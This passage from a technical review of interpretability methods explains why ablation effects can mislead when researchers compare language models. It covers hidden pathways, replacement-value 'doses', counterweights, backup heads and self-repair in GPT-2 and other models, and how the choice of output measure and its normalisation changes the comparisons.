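Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the ablation adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Likewise, if only a component's sign matters, changing its value from 2 to 30 has no effect on the output.

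A departure from natural activations does harm when it turns on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and passes the result on only if it is positive. The result is zero or negative for all four natural activations in the example. To change the network's answer from class B to class A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network answers A as the researcher predicted, but that answer depends entirely on a unit that no natural input activates.

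The same abnormal state can also be harmless on some prompts and harmful on others. In an extension of the example, the altered network still answers A until a value from the surrounding context passes 0.75, then switches to a third class. On natural inputs, that value would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. If the ablated state is abnormal, an ablation effect near zero on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence about other prompts.

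Grant and colleagues tested three popular interventions on language models: adding an average difference, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. None of these is a standard head ablation, and the divergence alone doesn't show that the conclusions of earlier studies are wrong.

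### Replacement values as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure where a replacement value lands relative to the signal it is meant to remove. Take two prompts that differ only in the information under study, such as a true statement and a false one. Let m be the midpoint between the component's activations on the two prompts, and let D be its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the present one. A replacement value v then has the dose

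dose = 2(m − v) / D

The prompt's own activation is m − D/2, which gives a dose of +1. The partner's activation gives −1, so the component signals the opposite class at full strength. The midpoint gives 0, which favours neither class.

Suppose that in one model m = 4 and D = 2, so the activation is 3 on the true statement and 5 on the false one. On the true statement, zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 4 / 2 = +4, which makes the signal for "true" four times as strong instead of removing it. On the false statement D is −2, so the dose is −4, which is four times the normal strength in the wrong direction. In a second model D is also 2 but m = 0.5. Zero ablation has a dose of +0.5 on the true statement, which removes half of the signal, and −0.5 on the false one.

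| Replacement value | Dose in model 1 (activations 3 and 5) | Dose in model 2 (activations −0.5 and 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +4 on the true statement, −4 on the false | +0.5 on the true statement, −0.5 on the false |
| Midpoint of the pair | 0 on both | 0 on both |
| Activation from the partner prompt | −1 on both | −1 on both |

Both components distinguish the statements by the same amount, but zeroing them pushes the first model strongly towards "true" on every prompt and the second model only slightly.

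The output measure partly determines whether this ruins the comparison. Suppose that in both models, at every dose, the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by twice the dose. Under zero ablation, the errors on the two prompts cancel, and the average logit difference falls from 2 to 0 in both models. The average loss, however, rises by 3.87 in the first model and 0.69 in the second, because a confident wrong answer raises the loss far more than a confident right answer lowers it. Ablating to the midpoint instead raises the average loss by 0.57 in both models.

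Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The dose on a single pair can still be far from 0 when D is small, because the formula divides by D. If the reference mean is 4, and a pair has a midpoint of 4.5 and a D of 0.2, the dose is 5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. With resampling from a balanced set, the dose is about equally likely to be near +1 or near −1, so the average is 0 although few prompts get a dose near 0.

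Even two heads in the same layer can receive quite different doses. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses from mean ablation for two such heads in GPT-2 small, both of which help to pick the right name. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of prompt pairs in one head and 40% in the other.

### Counterweights and self-repair

Ahmad and colleagues used doses to study how later parts of a model respond when a signal weakens. They tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and was paired with a prompt that changed one fact. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, and measured the difference between the average logit of the right answer words and that of the wrong ones.

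In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The experiment had two steps:

1. Set the core neurons to a chosen dose.
2. With the core held there, give one later unit the activation it has on the partner prompt, and record how much the logit difference falls.

The fall in step 2 is the later unit's contribution. It is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if the unit opposes it. For doses from −1 to +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

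contribution = own + γ × dose

Here *own* is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. If γ is positive, the unit passes the signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, the unit works against the signal, and they call it a counterweight.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then tested them at −0.5 and +0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²), depending on the model. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, this shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. A gentle curve fit better than a line.

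These results suggest another explanation for self-repair, which researchers often attribute to backup components. Suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the logit difference and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1. Removing the core neuron's signal also stops the counterweight from subtracting 1, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like self-repair, even though no backup component has switched on.

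For most units, the contribution stops changing linearly with the dose at about full inversion, a dose of −1. In the Gemma model, one counterweight's contribution, summed over the true and false statements, went from −2.1 in the intact model (a dose of 1) to +1.1 at a dose of −1. A straight line through those points would reach about +10.8 at a dose of −7, but the measured value was +3.9. Only 10 of the 68 units continued to change linearly beyond −1. A researcher therefore can't correct for an overdose by dividing the effect by the dose.

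It is less clear how far the explanation extends beyond this experiment, which covers one true/false task with the answer read at one position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about models in general. They also checked the explanation on GPT-2 small with the name-picking task. Of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the line, all of them counterweights. Two more barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled another head. This is good evidence that standing opposition can look like repair but, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out real backups that do nothing until an ablation activates them.

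### Changes of equal size with unequal effects

The effect of an ablation depends on how far it moves the activation, where the activation starts, and which way it moves. Researchers therefore can't make ablations comparable just by dividing each effect by the distance moved (the perturbation norm).

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the stretches where the output hardly changed *stable regions*. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

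This is a problem for comparisons between models of different sizes. A mild ablation might leave the large model inside a stable region and have almost no effect, while a slightly stronger one pushes it across the boundary and does more damage than in the small model. The strength of the ablation could then determine which model appears to depend more on what was ablated.

An ablation's effect also depends on its direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned activations towards chosen directions without changing their length. The most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive, measured by the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after. The researchers also tested directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. In all six models, getting the same effect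 took a larger change towards a mixture of two such directions than towards either alone, which was not the case for random directions. The typical result implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger, so the 70-fold range could distort a comparison much more.

A dispute about sparse autoencoders shows how the wrong control can mislead. Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, as summarised in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). This suggested that the autoencoder's errors were unusually harmful.

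Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and choosing a direction at random doesn't account for this. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two unrelated activations, and the damage was generally close to that from the reconstruction. The two were nearly the same in layer 6 but matched less well in some other layers. So most of the apparent problem came from using a control that did too little damage. The errors still aren't random noise, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation.

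Lee and Heimersheim also found that a change does more damage if it subtracts part of the original activation. This fits Jack Lindsey's earlier finding that ablating a latent damages a model much more than doubling it, even though both changes move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions. A matched random control for an ablation should therefore also remove something that is present. If the control only adds noise, the ablation may seem to have a specific effect just because it subtracts.

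### Checks to run before comparing

Researchers should run these checks in every model they compare, because passing in one model doesn't show that the others would pass. They should examine the combined activation, such as the residual stream after the component has added its output, as well as the replacement value. Under resample ablation, the replacement value is always one the model normally produces, so only the combination can be abnormal.

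**Vector length.** The simplest check is to divide the length of the residual stream vector after the ablation by its length before, and compare the ratio with the natural variation between prompts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for several interventions in Gemma 3. The ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10, which is within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 for the middle 90% of natural pairs.

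The paper also reports that the cosine similarity between the original and altered activations, which measures how closely their directions agree, was above 0.99. But 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so 0.99 may be unusually low if activations from different prompts all point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the average activation before computing the similarity would make the test more sensitive.

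Another result from the same paper is more convincing. Replacing the activations at each of two neighbouring tokens changed their direction by almost the same amount (similarity of 0.999 at both), but one replacement restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other restored none. General disruption would probably have had an effect in both cases.

If the length changes, the researcher can rerun the ablation with the normalisation factors fixed at their intact values. The difference between the two results shows how much of the effect comes from rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the counterweights they checked. They warn that this result doesn't carry over to deleting components, because their method swaps signals instead, and they recommend fixing the factors when components are deleted.

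Grant and colleagues suggest several measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones. One is its distance from a flat surface fitted through the nearest natural activations. To interpret that distance, a researcher needs a baseline, such as the same distance for natural activations left out of the reference set.

Activations can pass a simple version of this test and still differ from natural ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same average and correlations as natural ones. Natural activations usually grew longer as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layers, this difference separated the two kinds with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The artificial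 activations behaved more normally after more layers, so a check should also cover a few layers after the ablation.

An activation can be far from natural ones and still be harmless. To check whether it is, Grant and colleagues take the part of the change that lies off the natural surface, add it to other natural activations, and see whether the output changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) instead limits later activity to what occurs in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A large loss suggests that the answer depended on a hidden pathway. Neither test covers every context, so several kinds of prompts are still needed.

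**A graded series of strengths.** Instead of replacing the activation a with v in one step, a researcher can go part of the way:

a + k(v − a), for k = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1

At k = 0 the model is intact, and at k = 1 the ablation is complete. A steady rise between them suggests that the effect grows in proportion to the change. A flat stretch followed by a jump suggests that the ablation has crossed a boundary, so the effect at k = 1 depends heavily on how far past the boundary v lies. The claim that the component matters more in model A than in model B depends on the choice of strength if their curves cross, but not if A shows a larger effect at every strength.

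The same k can still produce different doses in two models. In the zero-ablation example, k = 0.5 gives a dose of +2.5 on the true statement in the first model and +0.75 in the second. Where matched prompt pairs are available, it is better to set the dose directly and compare the models at the same doses, from +1 through 0 to −1. Pairs with a very small D need separate treatment, because small errors in the activations produce large errors in the dose. Without matched pairs, the researcher can at least report each model's curve and how far each step moves the activation.

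## When a small effect hides a large dependence

Even when an ablation leaves a model in a normal state, its effect can be misleadingly small because another component can do the same job. Suppose model P answers correctly if either component A or component B is present, while model Q answers correctly only if A is present. The effect of an ablation is 1 if it makes the model answer wrongly and 0 otherwise.

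| Measurement | P | Q | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone | 0 | 1 | Does the model fail if it loses only A? |
| Ablate B alone | 0 | 0 | Does the model fail if it loses only B? |
| Ablate A and B together | 1 | 1 | Does the model need what A and B provide between them? |
| Shapley average for A | 0.5 | 1 | How much of the joint effect should A get credit for? |

Shapley averaging removes the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra damage from removing each component across those orders. In P, removing A before B does no damage and removing it after B does damage of 1, so A's average is 0.5. In Q, removing A does damage of 1 in either order, so its average is 1. The averages for A and B always add up to the joint effect.

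If components A and B carry the same signal in model P, and only A carries it in model Q, both models fail without the signal and so depend on it equally. A researcher who ablated only A would conclude that P doesn't use the signal. A's Shapley average also makes P look less dependent than Q, because it splits the credit between A and B. If a third component in P also carried the signal, A's share would fall to a third, although P would still fail without the signal.

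Kadem and Zheng point out that a well-known set of tests for explanations assumes that removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present. That assumption fails completely for P and partly for real language models.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured its preference for the right name by the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, which averaged 3.56. Three heads, which they called name movers, attended to "Mary" and copied it to the output.

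To check that they hadn't missed any copies, they ablated all three at once. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with three unrelated names so that the replacement held no information about which name had appeared twice. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled the originals, and two others copied both names equally. Heads that normally push against the right name also pushed less, and one began to push towards it.

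The usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it, can miss this kind of redundancy. In model P, a circuit containing only A would pass because A is enough to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If A is removed, the results differ because the full model still has B and the A-only circuit has no components left.

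Their 26-head circuit, which includes backup heads, stayed close to the full model when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads from both. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations to remove, some left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore still missing components that matter once others are removed.

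### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to cope with missing parts because its developers trained it with dropout. Results in *The Hydra Effect* show that dropout can't be the only cause. Its Google DeepMind researchers found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the company's Chinchilla family, which had no dropout in training. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and followed three steps:

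1. Measure each layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when the final normalisation is held fixed.
2. Replace the output of one layer at the last token with its output on other prompts.
3. Measure the direct effects of all later layers again.

If later layers did not compensate, ablating a layer should usually reduce the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller. In the examples shown, attention layer 20 contributed more after an earlier attention layer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 1 logit would then have an ablation effect of about 0.3.

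Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance between prompts. At that layer, though, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks that oppose the top answer, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

Opposition and backup can give the same effect when one component is ablated, but the output relies on that component's contribution only in the backup case. Suppose a layer adds 2 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 2. Ablating the layer changes nothing, because its contribution never reached the output. Now suppose instead that a backup adds 2 only when the layer is missing. Ablating the layer again changes nothing, but the output relies on the 2. Ablating both components distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays the same in the first and falls by 2 in the second.

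### Repair of individual heads

Whole layers are large targets, so Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda repeated the test on single heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They used ordinary text of the kind the models were trained on, and several model families, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

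If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens. It ranged from close to zero on some tokens to more than the head's original contribution on others, where the ablation made the model better at predicting the next word. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect with no clear relation to the damage from ablating it. Correcting every ablation effect by a fixed factor, such as dividing by 0.3 on the assumption that later layers restore 70%, would therefore be wrong.

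Some of the repair happens without a backup component. In the Pythia models, only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head, but some repair still occurs when such a head is ablated, because normalisation rescales the remaining contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, chosen as a clear example, normalisation enlarged these contributions on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

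Across many layers, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough guide. They measured it on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and counted any restoration below 0% as 0% and any above 100% as 100%. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restored 30% of the effect on every token, or all of the effect on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. In places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is different. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, normalisation would account for half of it.

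Part of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP block. In Llama-7B, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens tested, so a researcher can't remove this repair by ablating a fixed list of neurons.

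Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less of a problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out even with reduced effects. This argument supports the claim that a head has some effect, but not the claim that one model depends on a head twice as much as another, because a difference in repair alone could produce that ratio.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

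In model P, ablating B alone gives 0, just as it does in Q, where B does nothing. B's role in P only becomes visible once A is gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the name movers, and the method scores every other component u by

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

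E measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. If S contains only A, component B gets a positive score in P and zero in Q. Without the subtraction, a component that is important in both states would rank highly even if it were not a backup.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the three name movers as S and the eight known backups as the heads the method should find. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

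| Ranking method | AUC for the known backups |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation after removing S, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues also chose 16 wrong sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth. Using these as S gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so the method doesn't find the same backups after just any disturbance. The known backups were identified by removing the name movers, so some agreement with the method was likely. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five heads from measurements of the intact model alone, and the method reached an AUC of 0.983 on it.

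Despite its high AUC, the method placed only four of the eight known backups in its top eight and about six in its top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20. These eight may not be the only backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the other 133 heads to the logit difference rose about as much (from −0.77 to 0.39) as that of the known backups (from 0.57 to 1.68).

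The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests, using four kinds of primary heads with three prompt forms each. To measure how much each remaining head contributed to the repair, they removed S and fixed that head's output at its value in the intact model, so that it couldn't respond to the removal. The scores agreed with this measure in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

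They also tested conditional co-ablation on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight other models. They removed four induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the method, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four along with ten random heads. The method did more damage than random selection in every model. But in three models, choosing the ten heads with the largest single-ablation effects did more damage than the method. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, one of the three, it did 8.8 times the damage of random selection, compared with 4.6 times for conditional co-ablation.

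The method is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for a joint ablation if the researcher already knows a primary set. Its scores are less suitable for comparing amounts of backup between models. E squares the logit changes, so doubling every change quadruples the score.

### Fifteen name latents

A small joint effect doesn't always mean that a model has backups. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last token of the same name-picking task. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

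Ablating one of these latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then ablated several at once, in order of how selective they were.

| Latents ablated | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
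| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the latents are "contributory rather than necessary" and that the network has redundant pathways. The first conclusion is well supported. Each of the ten latents tested singly lowered the logit difference on its own name by 0.30 to 1.16, out of a lead of about 3.7.

The table is much weaker evidence for redundancy. Each latent stands for one name, so a prompt whose answer is "Mary" mainly loses the Mary latent, however many others are ablated. The ten single effects add up to 6.51. If the effects are additive and all 16 names are equally common, the average fall should be 6.51 / 16 = 0.41. The measured fall was 0.39, so backup isn't needed to explain the result for ten latents.

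Removing the last five latents made no further difference, which is harder to explain. They may have weaker effects, or they may represent names that the earlier latents already cover, since a dictionary can contain near-duplicate latents. Compensation is also possible, but telling these explanations apart would require measuring the effect of removing each of the five latents on its own.

The accuracy figures add little. Accuracy had already reached 98.4% after one latent, which could be a single error in 64 prompts. When the right name leads by 3.7 logits, the model can lose much of its preference for that name and still answer correctly.

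These latents are therefore "not necessary" in the narrow sense that GPT-2 usually picks the right name without them. This doesn't show that the model could do without the name information at that point. The 15 latents account for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so much of that information may remain in other latents. A better test would remove everything that identifies the right name on each prompt, first at the last token of layer 9 and then also at the earlier position where the name appears, since later heads can copy it from there.

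### Ablating several components in each model

Redundancy can make two models that rely equally on a signal look different under ablation. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer both before and after fine-tuning, and only its backups can replace them. If the backups restore 70% of the lost logits before fine-tuning but only 20% afterwards, ablating the head lowers the right answer's logit by 0.6 before fine-tuning and by 1.6 after.

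| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Effect of ablating the head and its backups | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Judged by the single effects alone, the model depends on the head 2.7 times as much as before. The joint effects show that it depends on the signal as much as before but has become worse at compensating for the loss of this head. An engineer who plans to prune the head needs the single effect, while the joint effect is the one to use for testing whether fine-tuning changed the model's use of the signal. None of the self-repair studies described here measured backup before and after fine-tuning, so this error is possible but they don't document a case of it.

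**Joint ablation** removes several components in the same run. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of their single effects, the components can probably stand in for each other, as in P. If it is smaller, they may work in sequence, so that removing either one does the same damage. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation to measure the joint effect and the sum of single effects in GPT-2 small, where the logit difference before ablation was 2.57.

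| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The redundancy between the two groups appears only when both are removed, so a joint ablation that leaves out the backups can be as misleading as a single ablation. Removing all 11 heads still left about half of the logit difference. The 1.30 therefore measures how much the model depends on these heads as a group, and may still underestimate how much it depends on the information they carry.

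**Plotting the effect against the number of components removed** shows where the damage begins. In P, removing A has an effect of 0, and removing B as well raises it to 1. In Q, the effect is 1 after removing A and stays at 1 after removing B as well. Both curves end at 1, but P's rises later because P has a backup. Gong and colleagues saw a milder version of this in GPT-2. As they removed zero, one, two and then three name movers, the average extra damage from also ablating one known backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. For random heads, it stayed between 0.009 and 0.017.

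The order of removal can change the curve. If a researcher ranks components once by their single effects, A and B in P both score 0 and may end up far apart in a long list of irrelevant components. The curve then stays flat until the researcher removes the second of them. Re-ranking the remaining components after each removal helps, because once either A or B is gone, the other has an effect of 1 and is removed next.

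Testing more combinations soon takes a lot of compute. The figures below are numbers of runs for a model with 144 heads, like GPT-2 small, excluding the run of the intact model. One run passes the whole set of prompts through the model once.

| Measurement | Runs |
|---|---|
| Every head alone | 144 |
| Conditional co-ablation with three primary heads | 283 |
| Removing 20 heads, ranking the rest again each time | 2,690 |
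| Every pair of heads | 10,296 |
| Shapley averages from 1,000 random orders | 144,000 |
| Every possible combination | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Conditional co-ablation is fast enough for large models. Gong and colleagues scored the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one GPU. Shapley averaging over a whole model takes a lot of compute and is also hard to interpret. When heads are removed in random order, about half of the others are already gone by the time a given head is removed, so most of the average comes from badly damaged models. Shapley averaging makes more sense within a small group, such as the name movers and their backups.

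Larger ablations also do more general damage, so each joint effect or curve needs a random control of the same size. The search for backups should be equally thorough in both models, with the same number of prompts and candidate heads. Otherwise the model searched more thoroughly will tend to have the larger joint effect and look more dependent on the signal for that reason alone.

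## Choosing the output measure and normalising it

Different output measures can give different comparisons of an ablation's effect in two models, even when the models differ only in confidence. Suppose model 2 is a copy of model 1 with every entry doubled in its last matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits. The two models have identical activations and always give the same top answer, but model 2's logits are twice as large. A researcher ablates the same head in both, on prompts with two possible answers. The logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's) falls from 3 to 2 in model 1 and from 6 to 4 in model 2.

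| Output measure | Effect in model 1 | Effect in model 2 | Model 2 ÷ model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in probability of the right answer | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Rise in loss | 0.078 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the intact predictions | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fraction of the logit difference lost | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

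Model 2 therefore relies on the head twice as much as model 1, about a fifth as much, or equally, depending on the measure. "Equally" is the sensible answer if the question is what the head contributes to the decision, because the two models compute the same thing until the last step. But the probabilities matter to someone who samples answers, because the ablation adds about 7 wrong answers per hundred in model 1 and fewer than 2 in model 2.

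Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence in this way, though rarely by one exact factor. It can also raise confidence by adding a constant. Suppose some other component of the fine-tuned model adds 3 to every logit difference, so that the ablation takes the logit difference from 6 to 5. The head now contributes 1 in both models, so the drop in the fraction lost, from 1/3 to 1/6, is misleading. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can plot the fine-tuned model's intact logit differences against the original's, with one point per prompt. Doubling gives a line through the origin with a slope of 2, and adding 3 gives a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 3, though a real fine-tune will probably show some of each.

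### Floors, ceilings and confidence

| Measure | Possible values | Where it stops responding |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Any | When both answers' logits change equally |
| Probability | 0 to 1 | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Loss | 0 upwards | Near 0, when the model is almost sure of the right answer |
| KL divergence | 0 upwards | For small changes, especially in a very confident model |
| Accuracy | 0 to 100% | Whenever the top answer stays the same |
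| Behaviour rate | 0 to 100% | Whenever no prompt crosses the line that defines the behaviour |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and, where they disagree, trusting the logit difference most. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the amount a component adds to the logit difference doesn't depend on the starting value. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

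The logit difference also leaves out anything that favours both answers equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Removing it would lower the probability of the right name, although the head has no part in choosing between the two people in the sentence. However, general damage can look like a specific effect, because an ablation that badly damages the model pushes its predictions towards uniform and the logit difference towards zero. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two answers separately.

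Because probability can't fall below zero, it can fail to reveal a component that lowers the right answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda found such a case using patching, which runs the model on an altered prompt and restores one component's activation from the original prompt. A head that works against the right answer has a negative effect in this setup. In the name-picking task, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03 on the altered prompts, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as harmful if its effect was below −0.027. Using probability alone, they would have missed one of the two heads known to push against the right name, because its effect was −0.022. They could detect both heads using logit difference.

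The measure can also change which part of a prompt seems to matter most. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, and divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total at its middle tokens. When they altered the prompt by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

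Accuracy misses changes at both ends of its range. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right, although its mean log-probability for the right word was −0.83, or a typical probability of 44%. Ablating Huang's selected heads lowered that log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third, but accuracy doesn't change if the right word is still the top guess. On the arithmetic questions, where accuracy was already 0.0%, the mean log-probability was −7.44 and could still fall.

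KL divergence measures change across the whole prediction instead of in one or two chosen answers, so it suits questions about general damage. But it has no sign, so an ablation that improves the model's predictions can have the same KL divergence as one that worsens them.

An ablation's effect on a behaviour rate, such as the share of prompts that a model refuses, depends on how many prompts lie close to the threshold for that behaviour. Suppose that a model refuses when its logit difference in favour of refusing is above zero. In model A the differences are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and in model B from 0 to 2. An ablation that lowers all of them by 1 cuts the refusal rate from 100% to 90% in A and from 100% to 50% in B. The change in refusal rate is the right result to report if the question is how many refusals would disappear. But it would be wrong to infer that the component contributes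 five times as much in B, because the ablation lowers the logit difference by the same amount in both models. Plotting both models' logit differences before ablation would show why the rates fall by different amounts.

### What each normalisation removes

Normalising an effect means dividing it by a quantity, or subtracting one from it, to remove a difference between the models that is unrelated to the component. In the table, s and a are the model's score and the activation before the ablation, and s′ and a′ are their values after it. The last column applies each formula to the doubled-logit example, using the logit difference as the score.

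| Normalisation | Formula | Model 2 ÷ model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | s − s′ | 2 |
| Fraction of the intact score | (s − s′) / s | 1 |
| Fraction of the range down to a floor f | (s − s′) / (s − f) | 1, if f also doubles |
| Fraction of a reference intervention's effect R | (s − s′) / R | 1 |
| Effect per unit of perturbation norm | (s − s′) / ‖a′ − a‖ | 2 |
| Excess over the mean m of random controls | (s − s′) − m | 2 |
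| Excess in units of the controls' spread | (s − s′ − m) / SD | 1 |
| Rank among the model's components | position in order of s − s′ | Same rank |

Dividing by the perturbation norm doesn't help here, because the ablation moves the activation by the same distance in both models. Subtracting the control mean doesn't help either, because the effects of the random ablations double as well.

### Fraction of the intact score

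*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a study of patching along single directions, calls this fraction the *fractional logit difference decrease*. It prefers this measure to the share of predictions that flip, for much the same reasons that count against accuracy. The fraction makes sense only if a score of zero means none of the behaviour is left and the intact score is well above zero. A logit difference meets the first condition, since zero means the answers have equal logits.

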